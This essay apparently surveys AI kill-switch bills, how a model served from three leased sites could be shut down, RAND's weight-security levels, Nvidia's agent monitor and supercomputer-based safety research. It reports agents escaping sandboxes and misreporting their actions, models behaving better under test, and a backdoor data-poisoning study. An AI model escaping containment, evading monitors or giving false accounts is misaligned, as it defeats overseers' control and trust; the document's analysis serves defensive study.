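The bill's sponsors also mentioned a shutdown that had already happened. According to Tom's Hardware, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and customers regained access the next day.

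That episode suggests that the government can already cut off public access to a model quickly, using a law written for another purpose, if the developer cooperates. The order concerned who could use the models and did not involve electricity. The episode provides little evidence of what would happen if a developer refused or the model itself interfered.

### Where the proposals stand

The AI Kill Switch Act is still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it.

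Republican Senator John Kennedy's separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, would require developers to install a switch but let them decide when to use it. On September 16 he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, and fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul wanted a committee to study the subject first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay. Representative Tom Kean introduced a House bill with the same name on September 24.

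Another bipartisan proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the standards agency NIST develop guidelines for controlling AI agents. It would give engineers more to do than the other bills would, since somebody has to define what counts as a working switch and how to test it. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in mid-September that the Senate had no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill or on two other AI bills, from Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley.

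Newsom's executive order of September 18, 2026, revived parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). It gave state agencies until November 16 to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms for the most advanced models (Mills, 2026, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*). It also told them to consider placing independent inspectors inside AI companies. Newsom named experts to help on September 23. The order asks only for recommendations, so it doesn't oblige any company to install a switch.

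### Stopping one model at three leased sites

Suppose the AI Kill Switch Act has become law, and DHS orders a developer to shut down a model it serves from three sites. At site A, the developer leases a whole building. At site B, it leases two of the ten halls in a colocation data center, whose other tenants include a hospital group and a payroll company. At site C, it rents servers from a cloud company that runs other customers' work on neighboring machines. The order applies to the developer but not to its three landlords.

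The developer's engineers should first turn off the automatic systems that keep the service available. If they only stopped the model at site A, those systems would send its users to sites B and C and might try to restart the stopped copies.

Next, they should block outgoing connections from the model's servers at all three sites at the same time, and cancel every credential the model can use. Doing this one site at a time would warn a system that was trying to escape and leave it a way out. Then they can stop the model everywhere, keeping its weights and logs as the bill requires, and report to DHS, which has to verify the shutdown. The landlords could help verify it, because power use at site A and in the two halls at site B should drop sharply.

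Every computer in the three buildings still has power at this point, and the other tenants may not have noticed anything. The developer's customers have, because any product that relies on the model stops working unless it can switch to another one. The bill directs DHS to consider this disruption when writing its rules, including whether to have companies move essential services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

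If the developer refuses, or has lost control of its systems, DHS would need either a court order or the cooperation of the companies that host them. The owner of site A can cut power to the building, which stops everything the developer runs there, including unrelated models. The operator of site B can open the breakers for the two halls without affecting the hospital group and the payroll company, provided the halls have separate circuits. At site C, the cloud company can suspend the developer's account and shut down its rented servers, but cutting power to whole racks would interrupt other customers' work.

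Calling the electricity companies should come last. If the utility disconnects site B, all ten halls switch to batteries and then generators, and the model keeps running. Neighbors on the same power line who have no generator lose their electricity immediately. To stop the model at site B, somebody also has to enter the building and shut down the backup supply, which takes down the hospital group's and the payroll company's servers too. The authorities would have to do the same at the other two sites, possibly with different utilities, before the model stopped completely.

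### An outage by another name

Much of the technology press has covered shutdown orders from the point of view of users who would lose the service. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, a feature for IT Pro, that a switch could disrupt operations around the world, and tells organizations to have a plan. This treats loss of control as a problem IT departments already know, the sudden loss of an important supplier. The advice is sensible, and a company could follow it without an opinion on whether AI might resist its operators.

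The advice could also make shutdowns safer, because a model is easier to switch off when its customers have a tested fallback. Officials would hesitate to stop a model if hospitals had no alternative, and a developer could cite its customers' dependence to argue against a shutdown order.

TechTarget reported in August that companies were already asking AI suppliers for contracts that would let them stop the suppliers' systems. This is in addition to the promise buyers have always wanted, that a service will stay up.

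Data center operators, utilities and Uptime Institute appear to have said very little in public about the bills. The four organizations that Tom's Hardware lists as backers of the AI Kill Switch Act are all AI policy or safety groups. None of the experts Hall interviewed for Scientific American runs a data center. Operators and utilities may have said so little because the bill imposes no requirements on landlords or electricity companies.

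A Tom's Hardware reader was one of the few people to discuss the physical side from experience. He wrote that he had operated very large circuit breakers hundreds of times, and explained that an operator can remove the fuses that allow a breaker to close remotely, or "rack out" the breaker, which means pulling it away from its contacts. No software can restore the power after that, so he concluded that an unstoppable computer is a myth.

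He was right about one computer, and his method addresses the worry that an AI system might turn itself back on. Other readers replied that an advanced system would run in many places at once. Another commenter thought people were the weak point, because they would want to call their manager first or would have second thoughts. Colgan and colleagues spend much of their white paper on these two difficulties.

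In a TechRadar opinion article, *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, Smith (2026) rejects the switch altogether and favors containment. In computer security, containment usually means limiting what a compromised system can reach, so that a failure doesn't spread. The three-site example supports part of that view, since blocking the model's connections matters more than cutting its power. But a switch is still needed, because containment keeps the model on known machines just long enough for somebody to turn them off.

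## AI safety recast as security engineering

Security engineers already do work close to keeping a model on known machines while it may be trying to leave. Reliability engineers mostly plan for parts that fail by chance, and IEEE's request for a fail-safe standard left out the possibility that a system might resist being stopped. Security engineers assume an opponent who studies the defenses and looks for the weakest point. They can take loss of control seriously just by adding the AI system to their list of possible opponents.

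Security also has published standards, products and, in most large companies, a department with a budget. An engineer who might not know how to start preventing loss of control would know how to start stopping a file from leaving a building. In August 2026, Nvidia's safety and security staff wrote in *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* that securing AI agents "doesn't require reinventing security". They thought old principles, such as giving each user as little access as possible, would still work if engineers applied them in the right places.

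### RAND's five levels

The file most important to protect from theft is the one containing a model's weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a similar model in 2024 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it. A thief can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so theft can undo the developer's alignment work.

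*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines how to prevent the theft of model weights. RAND interviewed about 30 experts, identified 38 ways attackers could get at the weights, and defined five security levels (SLs), each based on the kind of attacker it should usually stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
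|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, a cloud provider's data center |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Guards, logged visits, weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Dedicated machines for weights, software that lets staff use a model without copying it, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their routine operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights during use, four layers |
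| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

The security levels are based on expert judgment, and the experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

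Most of the people RAND interviewed were security or AI specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND's breakdown of interviewees has no category for people who design chips or run data centers. The experts RAND thanks include Paul Christiano, who had helped write IEEE's 2016 chapter on superintelligence.

### What SL5 asks of a facility

At SL5, weights that aren't in production use stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. Staff inspect devices regularly and disable most communication in hardware. There is no backup method for recovering encryption keys, so losing a key could mean losing the model.

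The requirement to put security ahead of availability may be the hardest for data center engineers to accept. In RAND's example, staff could diagnose a critical fault in production by connecting an outside device to the isolated network. At SL5 they are not allowed to connect it, even if the system stays down longer.

Limits on outgoing data, which start at SL4, are meant to slow the theft of model weights. If the hardware allowed only one megabit a second to leave, copying a terabyte of weights would take 93 days instead of the 13 minutes it takes at 10 gigabits a second, which would give staff a much better chance of noticing. At five kilobytes per answer, the slow connection could still carry 25 of the model's answers a second, probably enough for a small research team but not for a public chatbot. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful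 and cheap, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate work.

A limit on connection speed works equally well against a spy and a model trying to copy itself. This is the best argument for treating loss of control as a security problem, because an engineer can install the same protection without deciding which threat is more likely.

### An alignment researcher's task force

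The SL5 Task Force, which started in March 2025, brought in the infrastructure engineers. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, data center operators and chip providers joined security staff from AI laboratories and people from government. The group had about 40 members in May 2025, and its technical track alone had 100 by March 2026. It wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within about six months of deciding to, rather than all move immediately. That requires designing the buildings and chips years earlier.

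The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) assumes an attack on the scale of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft is a set of additions to NIST's existing catalog of security controls, so companies already using the catalog can see what is new. The target date is 2028 or 2029.

The draft would make parts of an AI data center resemble the rooms where US agencies handle intelligence secrets. People would enter through double-door vestibules that stop anyone from following them in, and shielding would keep electronic signals from leaking out. The weights would stay in "enclaves", each in a single building, where machines run only code that staff have tested and signed. To move more data out of an enclave than its connection allowed, people would have to carry it on encrypted drives.

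Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether that rule would make it impractical to split a training run between distant sites. Researchers who want governments to monitor computing power might welcome this side effect, because it would keep large runs easy to detect.

The task force's co-leader, Lisa Thiergart, came to security from alignment and deliberately recast AI safety concerns as security problems. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from a training program for AI safety researchers, describes her earlier work on steering a model through its internal activity. She then founded a technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose chief operating officer had co-chaired IEEE's superintelligence committee. The aims listed in her own profile, Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, include containing loss-of-control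 risks to buy time for alignment research.

In *Security*, a talk to an AI safety audience, Thiergart (2025) said that developers should treat AI systems as "novel types of insider threats". The 2026 draft repeats the idea but has no measures designed specifically for a misaligned model. Thiergart and colleagues say that defenses against states and against such a model largely overlap, and they expect later versions to address misaligned models more directly.

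The overlap is good for attempts to copy weights out of the building and weaker elsewhere. The draft's personnel rules include interviews with candidates and their references, and restrictions after someone leaves the job, none of which has an obvious equivalent for a model. The draft also requires two people to authorize critical operations. If a company replaced both people with copies of one AI system, the copies might share the same flaw and approve the same bad request.

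### How far developers had got by late 2026

Developers had begun to make security commitments before RAND finished its security levels. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties precautions to a model's capabilities (Anthropic, 2023). OpenAI released a similar framework that December. RAND observed that such policies often named the attackers a model should withstand but had no concrete plans for stopping them.

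Anthropic tightened its protection against weight theft in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025). Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, requires protection against insiders. It also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, approved of this but doubted that the policy would hold Anthropic to the standard it recommended for the industry.

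Outsiders have trouble checking how well a company is doing. Anthropic publishes a safety roadmap with passages removed, partly to avoid helping attackers, and shows the full version to its full-time employees, its board and the trust that oversees the company. Withholding such details is normal in security but awkward for AI safety, where much of the effort in recent years has gone into getting developers to disclose more.

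In May 2025, Thiergart's personal assessment was that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 or working on SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. More recently, IAPS's *After Mythos* concluded that most frontier companies were still vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals, and called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. Thiergart's group has been building mock SL5 facilities with AI laboratories, according to MATS. No developer appears to have claimed that a working facility meets SL5.

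In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive gave the clearest sign that a company would slow its own work to improve security. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly for two separate tasks, improving the security of its weights and improving the quality of its alignment.

Others want the government to take over part of the work. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a national effort in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should treat the laboratories' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

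Developers also have to protect more than a model's weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the five-level approach to the techniques behind a model and counts 44 ways of stealing them. Someone can pass on some of these techniques in a short conversation, so limiting a cable's speed won't protect them.

### Keeping weights encrypted while a chip uses them

Confidential computing is the part of this work that depends most on chip engineers. Companies routinely encrypt data in storage and on the network, but a processor ordinarily has to decrypt it before working on it, and an intruder who controls the machine can read it then. With confidential computing, the data is readable only inside a protected part of the hardware. The owner of a model's weights releases the decryption key after attestation shows that the approved software is running there.

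RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the best next step for protecting model weights, although it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. Nvidia has since sold accelerators with this feature, but Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection relies partly on a secure area of the server's main processor, so the accelerator can't protect itself alone. Manufacturers also generally exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees, and a state that wanted the weights badly enough might well attempt one. Thiergart and colleagues advise AI companies to approach chipmakers during the design stage, because nobody can add these protections later.

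The Open Compute Project had been working for several years to protect cloud companies and their customers from tampered hardware. At its 2022 summit, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia presented Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that holds its identity and checks its firmware. In 2023 the Open Compute Project started S.A.F.E., a program in which independent firms review manufacturers' firmware so that each cloud company doesn't have to commission its own review. Both efforts began before RAND's final report, and an SL5 facility would need components like these. Engineers with no particular interest in alignment had therefore already built some of what alignment researchers later wanted.

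### Nvidia's watchdog for AI agents

AI agents gave hardware companies a more urgent reason to get involved. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, each reported agents that had exceeded their intended limits. Some had reached the open internet from a laboratory environment or entered other companies' systems. According to Nvidia's August article, the agents were working on long tasks with some usual safeguards reduced.

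Nvidia (2026) announced its Open Agent Safety Platform on September 28. The company said existing security controls were insufficient and agents needed a layer of protection that didn't depend on the agents behaving well. It compared this approach to that of web browsers, which became much safer when their designers stopped trusting web pages and isolated each one from the rest of the computer.

The platform's open-source software, OpenShell, runs an agent in an isolated environment on the main processor and applies rules about what the agent may reach. A monitor called Sentry runs on a separate networking processor, which sits on the machine's only route to the AI model. From there, Sentry can record what the agent does and block actions that break the rules.

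The browser comparison is helpful up to a point. A web page needs very little access to a computer, so the user loses almost nothing when it is isolated. Companies want agents because they can read internal documents, change software and send messages, and every such permission makes the isolation less complete.

Nvidia wants AI laboratories, hardware suppliers and the businesses that use agents to share responsibility for safety. In July it launched a group of technology companies, described in its *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, to develop open defenses for agents. The alliance has also proposed an exchange for reports of AI incidents and near misses. People in aviation have learned from such reports for decades, and the AI reports could be valuable even to people who disagree about why an agent misbehaved.

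Trade journalists emphasized different parts of the September announcement. Hale (2026), in *Nvidia launches new AI safety program*, wrote in TechRadar that the aim was to stop models escaping their sandboxes, which is close to how an alignment researcher would describe it. Bosch (2026), writing for the security trade in *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform to Put Guardrails Around Autonomous AI*, stressed that businesses were giving agents more access to their data and systems.

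In the Network World article *Nvidia built the AI factory*, Kerravala (2026) welcomed Nvidia's attention to security. He had been urging the company to say more about the subject, and thought it was now putting security at the center of its AI strategy. In 2025, he noted, researchers at the security firm Wiz had disclosed a critical flaw in Nvidia's software for isolating programs that could let a program escape. He wrote that such a flaw is a risk to the whole industry because so many AI systems run on that software. A flaw in a widely used safety platform would pose the same risk.

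Schilling's 2026 article on the German site Hardwareluxx is titled *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("Nvidia monitors Nvidia"). A customer who bought the full design would rely on one company for the processor running the agent, the software confining it and the device monitoring both. Separate hardware protects against an agent that has taken over the main processor. It offers less protection against a mistake that Nvidia's engineers make in both the processor and the separate hardware, which is partly why RAND asked for independent layers.

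Nvidia has a commercial interest in Sentry, which runs on processors that Nvidia sells. In the announcement, Nvidia also acknowledged that the summer's incidents had started a serious debate about the pace of agent development. Its answer was to speed up safety work, and it added that security had let the internet grow faster. As a supplier of hardware for AI development, Nvidia would naturally prefer that answer to a pause. A separate monitor is a sensible precaution despite these interests.

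### Huang on pessimists, and the White House Accord

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at the time of the launch that AI's potential depends on solving safety. He had sounded less sympathetic in January, when he complained on the *No Priors* podcast that respected people had done a lot of damage with talk of the end of the world, and that so much pessimism was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer.

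The two remarks are consistent if safety is an engineering problem that gets easier with more spending. On that view, an engineer can work on containing agents and still think warnings about catastrophe are harmful. Huang seems to have adopted the safety work without the reasoning that led alignment researchers to ask for it. In 2025, Nvidia refused to build kill switches into its chips for outsiders to use. The new platform doesn't contradict that refusal, because customers choose whether to use it.

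Nvidia has also made promises to the government. On September 29, the day after the launch, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters, the White House said in December that Nvidia and five other companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, so Nvidia may have to choose its auditors before it knows what they will be checking. The other five develop AI models on a large scale, and it is less clear what an AI safety audit of a chip company should cover.

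### What security leaves out

Nvidia attributed the summer's breakouts to a combination of tools, time and ambiguous instructions, and mentioned that some agents had misreported what they did. A security engineer would respond to the false reports by keeping records the agents can't alter. An alignment researcher would also want those records, but would then ask why the agents had given false accounts and whether they would do so again when nobody was recording.

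Security measures handle theft, unauthorized access and escape fairly well, but they help much less when a system does harm with access it is supposed to have. For example, an agent asked to review changes to a power plant's control software might approve one that it knows is faulty. If it used its own credentials, read only permitted files and sent its answer to the right place, a monitor would record every step but detect no violation. Nvidia recommends independent checks and human approval for high-impact changes, which would help if the human reviewer could find the fault, but fewer reviewers will be able to do so as agents take on more difficult work.

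Nvidia's August article distinguishes controls that influence what an agent tries to do, such as training and instructions, from infrastructure that limits what it can do. It describes both as necessary but only the infrastructure as "authoritative", and concedes that "Policy can still be wrong". IEEE's committee had the opposite priority in 2016. It wanted the system's own design to make it safe, with containment and monitoring only as a fallback.

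Security engineers can fairly reply that confinement is useful whatever the system's goals are. An agent might delete a database because it has the wrong objective, misunderstood a request or read a document in which a criminal had hidden instructions. Denying it permission to delete the database prevents the deletion in all three cases. Nobody knows how to verify a model's goals reliably, but operators have to decide now what access to give it. Nvidia's engineers advise treating the model and everything else above the security boundary as possibly "mistaken, compromised, or adversarial", which is a more cautious assumption than many people who worry about alignment make in their own daily use of AI.

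They also recommend that a system with a missing or outdated control move to a safer state that engineers have approved in advance. In some facilities, this means continuing to operate in a controlled way instead of stopping abruptly. Emil Vlad had asked IEEE for much the same in 2018.

The reply is weaker for systems much more capable than today's. Thiergart told her audience that no specification could contain a superintelligence indefinitely, and that strong containment would only give people time to find better solutions. How useful that time is depends on what developers do with it, and Thiergart wants them to work on alignment. Nvidia's announcement presents the same kind of barrier as a way to develop agents faster. If developers use it that way, they could sooner reach systems that nobody can contain.

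## Supercomputing centers as testers of AI models

Confining an AI system gives people more time, but someone still has to find out what the system can do and why it misbehaves. Supercomputing centers have some obvious qualifications for this work: they own thousands of accelerators, they don't sell AI models, and their staff have spent decades checking whether a computer's answers can be trusted.

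### Shared machines and simulated warheads

Governments pay for most large scientific supercomputers, and researchers apply for time on them instead of renting it. Almost 60 projects shared about 100,000 GPU hours on the first phase of Isambard-AI, a University of Bristol machine, between January and early June 2025, according to TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used*. Commercial operators care most about availability, whereas public centers have traditionally tried to keep their machines busy. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) criticizes this habit for favoring high throughput over high impact.

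A long simulation, like a training run, can resume from its last saved state, so a supercomputing center needs less backup power. *Isambard-AI*, McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods's (2024) account of designing and building the Bristol supercomputer, describes a site that draws up to 5 megawatts and has only a small diesel generator for short interruptions. Cutting the site off from the grid would therefore probably stop most of its work, unlike at many commercial sites.

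Simulations also usually need 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors can grow over billions of steps, while AI models can work with 8-bit ones. Isambard-AI's 5,448 Nvidia chips can perform about 21 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at 8 bits but only about 0.25 × 10¹⁸ at 64 bits.

Supercomputing centers' experience of checking answers comes partly from nuclear weapons work. The United States carried out its last explosive nuclear test in 1992, and its weapons laboratories have since relied on simulations to judge whether aging warheads would still work. The laboratories verify a simulation by checking that the program solves its equations correctly, and validate it by checking that those equations describe the real world. For validation, scientists might use the simulation to predict the result of a laboratory experiment or an old nuclear test and compare the prediction with the measurements.

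Some of this discipline carries over to AI, such as keeping test data separate from the data used to build the model. But nobody has an equation for how a language model should behave, or an instrument that measures alignment. Unlike a piece of plutonium, a language model can also recognize a test and behave better than usual.

### What Rick Stevens asked for

Rick Stevens, who leads computing research at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, proposed that the national laboratories work on AI risk. He had helped organize seven meetings on AI for science over four years, with more than 1,300 participants. In September 2023 he appeared before the Senate's energy committee, which oversees the Department of Energy (DOE) and its 17 national laboratories.

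The written statement *Testimony of Rick Stevens* (2023) called for an AI effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Most of it would go toward building AI for science, energy and national security. DOE would also act as a "trusted neutral party" that assessed other organizations' models, automated as much of the testing as possible and offered its methods to regulators. The program would support basic research on preventing harmful behavior in future systems. Stevens mostly described dangers from misuse, such as a small group secretly developing a chemical, biological or cyber threat.

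Stevens was more explicit about alignment when senators questioned him. Joe Manchin, the committee's chairman, asked how to stop chatbots from helping people to cause a pandemic. According to the transcript in Rev's *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*, Stevens replied that more than 1,000 large language models were circulating in the United States and over 100 in China, far too many for people to evaluate by hand. He wanted to test them with supercomputers and other AI systems. He then called building models that reliably follow human values a fundamental research problem. "We don't know how to do it," he said, adding that companies, laboratories and universities didn't know either.

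This is full adoption, since Stevens, a senior figure in supercomputing, stated the alignment problem much as an alignment researcher would. But in his opening remarks he had also proposed a decade-long effort to build what he said some might call "a super-intelligence for science". Many alignment researchers would object to building such a system before anyone knew how to align it. Stevens put building it and working on alignment in the same program, and didn't say whether one should come first.

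### Nuclear secrets and trustworthy science

David Turk, then DOE's deputy secretary, told the hearing that companies can't know every way their models might help a weapons program, because much of the relevant information is secret. This was a better reason to involve the laboratories than their computing power, since DOE employs people who are cleared to see that information.

The White House took up the idea the following month. In the October 2023 executive order, it set reporting thresholds for large training runs and directed DOE to develop tools and testbeds for checking whether AI systems could contribute to nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats. Some of the cooperation with developers continued after the order ended. In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the DOE agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, to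 test what its models might reveal about weapons. In August 2025, the company announced that the two had built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and concerning ones. It was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests.

The nuclear administration contributed knowledge that no company could have bought about how to recognize dangerous questions. The work didn't obviously require a supercomputer, and it concerned people misusing a model rather than a model escaping control.

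When DOE's researchers wrote about AI in general, their concerns were usually closer to reliability than to alignment. Turk told senators that the department's May 2023 report, *AI for Science, Energy and Security*, met a need for scientific grounding in areas such as bias, security, validation and AI's effect on jobs. In a Business Wire release that June, Stevens called DOE "the natural leader for developing trustworthy, responsible AI" in support of the energy transition and nuclear deterrence.

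The Trillion Parameter Consortium, which laboratories, universities and companies formed in November 2023, uses "trustworthy" in a similar way. (Parameters are a model's weights.) The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility describes the consortium's purpose as "advancing trustworthy and reliable AI for scientific discovery". The planned work includes designing very large models, preparing scientific data and adapting AI software to the fastest supercomputers. The consortium also wants thorough evaluations, which Mission Critical Magazine's *New global consortium to develop trustworthy AI models for science* describes as measuring "scientific task learning and reliability". Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2023) reports that the scientist leading its contribution looked forward to training models on DOE's largest machines.

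A model that invents a chemical reaction is untrustworthy in the consortium's sense, whatever caused the mistake. An alignment researcher would worry more about a model that could give the right answer but withheld it. Good scientific tests might catch both problems, but only if the model behaved the same way in the test as in the laboratory. The consortium's founders extended the older practice of validation to a new kind of program, and nothing in their stated aims suggests they expected the program to resist testing.

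### Isambard-AI and the safety summit

Britain went further and set aside time on a public supercomputer for a body that tests AI models. The machine was originally meant to address British researchers' lack of hardware rather than safety. A report called *The Future of Compute* had recommended a national AI facility for that reason in spring 2023. The University of Bristol offered to host 3,000 GPUs that July, and officials then asked for the largest system that would fit within the site's 5-megawatt limit. They announced the award in September, seven weeks before Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit.

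Around the time of the summit, the UK government promised its Frontier AI Taskforce, which was studying risks such as bioweapons and cyberattacks, priority access to the machine. It said the machine would also support the new AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues say AI safety became a priority for the national facility because of the summit. Their own design criteria were fast construction, sustainability, performance and easy access for people used to cloud computing.

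Bristol's engineers turned the institute's mission into requirements they could build to. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024) describes supporting that mission as a matter of meeting rules on access control and cybersecurity. This reframing is useful because a safety researcher may need to run a model without its safeguards on a machine that hundreds of other people use. Isambard-AI's internal network can keep each group's traffic separate by labeling every packet of data. Users can't see or change the labels, and neither could a model running with a user's permissions.

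The institute's share of the machine is less clear. Slides from an April 2024 cybersecurity workshop, hosted by the research council STFC (2024), list the institute among several ways to get time on the machine but give no amounts. In the 2025 roadmap, ministers guaranteed the institute dedicated capacity to divide up as it saw fit, but again gave no figure. The industry association techUK welcomed the plan but wanted more detail on allocation.

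Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips would provide about 48 million GPU hours a year if they ran continuously. Start-ups in the government's Sovereign AI program can receive up to 1 million GPU hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The largest awards in open competition are 1.4 million, or about 3% of a year's total. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists fields such as nuclear fusion, medicine and quantum technology as priorities for those awards, but not AI safety. An academic who wants to study alignment on that scale may therefore do better to go through the institute.

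### What safety researchers did with it

Geodesic Research, a nonprofit in Cambridge, used the institute's grant of time on Isambard-AI to test a way to stop a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as dangerous medical advice, from becoming misaligned in unrelated ways. O'Brien, Young and colleagues say in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) that their study was possible only because of this grant.

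Researchers added an invented word to the vocabulary of a model with 120 billion weights. Before its final training, they trained it on synthetic documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave in situations marked by this word but behave well everywhere else. They then trained it on harmful advice with the word present and tested it without the word. They hoped the model would limit the bad behavior to the marked situations.

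It partly worked. The model gave risky advice in 21% of its answers, compared with 49% for a version not trained on the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rate was 17% instead of 41%. But when O'Brien and colleagues told the model it was in "quarantine mode", without using the invented word, the rates went back up to 51% and 37%. Adding more documents didn't reliably help. Across nine models trained on different amounts, results were best at 300 million tokens and had worsened by 1.8 billion. Openly asking for harmful advice during training, an existing and much simpler technique, worked as well or better.

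The experiment depended on training many versions of a model that differed in one respect, so nobody could have learned this by questioning a finished commercial model. The same is true of an earlier Geodesic study, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which got some of its computing from Bristol's supercomputing center. The researchers trained small models from scratch on different mixtures of writing about AI. Adding stories in which AI systems behave well cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. The choices were between two options in short written scenarios, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent would act over a long task.

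The AI Security Institute has also used the machine for its own work. Hazell (2026), in *UK Sovereign AI*, names a study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents online hoping a developer will train on them. The institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. As few as 250 documents gave every model a hidden trigger for bad behavior, according to the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*. Earlier researchers had assumed that attackers would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

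### Whose concern it is

Providing machine time is a real commitment, but in Britain most of that commitment came from ministers, who guaranteed the AI Security Institute's access. The institute then chose to share some of its time with Geodesic. The Bristol center's help with *Alignment Pretraining* is closer to adoption of alignment concerns by the supercomputing community itself, but a center supports many projects without sharing their motives. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* lists research on heart disease, skin cancer, air pollution and sick cattle, along with one project on how easily people can corrupt AI agents.

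In June 2026, just after Anthropic had withdrawn two models worldwide in response to US export controls, Hazell, who manages relations with the Bristol center's users, wrote, "If you rent your AI from abroad, someone else holds the off switch." Alignment researchers want to be sure that people can stop a model, but Hazell was worried that foreigners could stop the models Britain relied on. He saw this as the whole case for Britain having AI of its own.

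The trade press has given the safety work some attention. Computer Weekly's *Bristol goes live with UK AI supercomputer* named the AI Safety Institute as a user when the first phase opened. A year later, insideHPC's *£225M HPE-NVIDIA ‘Isambard-AI’ Supercomputer Launched in UK* (2025) quoted the university's vice-chancellor on the machine's speed and the scientific breakthroughs to come. Two articles are too few to establish how often the press covers the subject, but they fit with Lockwood's account of the SC26 conference, where the talk on AI agents that he singled out was about the load agents put on shared machines.

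Supercomputing centers have so far mostly supplied computing capacity to people who were already concerned about AI alignment. Stevens is a prominent exception, but he was describing a research program he wanted Congress to fund.

### Is testing an excuse for bigger machines?

Supercomputing centers always want larger machines, and a skeptic could suspect that AI risk is just their newest argument for them. The 2023 hearing gives this suspicion some support. When Manchin asked about pandemics, Turk said this was "exactly why we need to invest in these capabilities". Andrew Wheeler of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which builds DOE's supercomputers, also asked for continued investment. Nextgov's headline, *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach* (2023), suggests that at least one reporter saw a bid for leadership.

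Simple testing needs little hardware. Suppose a laboratory put 10,000 questions to each of the 1,000 American models that Stevens mentioned, and every answer was 1,000 tokens long. A model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion operations per token, so its test would take 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. A chip running at 10¹⁴ operations a second, a tenth of its peak, would finish in under six hours. Testing all 1,000 models would take about 5,600 GPU hours, or around one hour on the whole of Isambard-AI. Testing agents on long tasks could easily take a hundred times as much computing, or a few days on the same machine.

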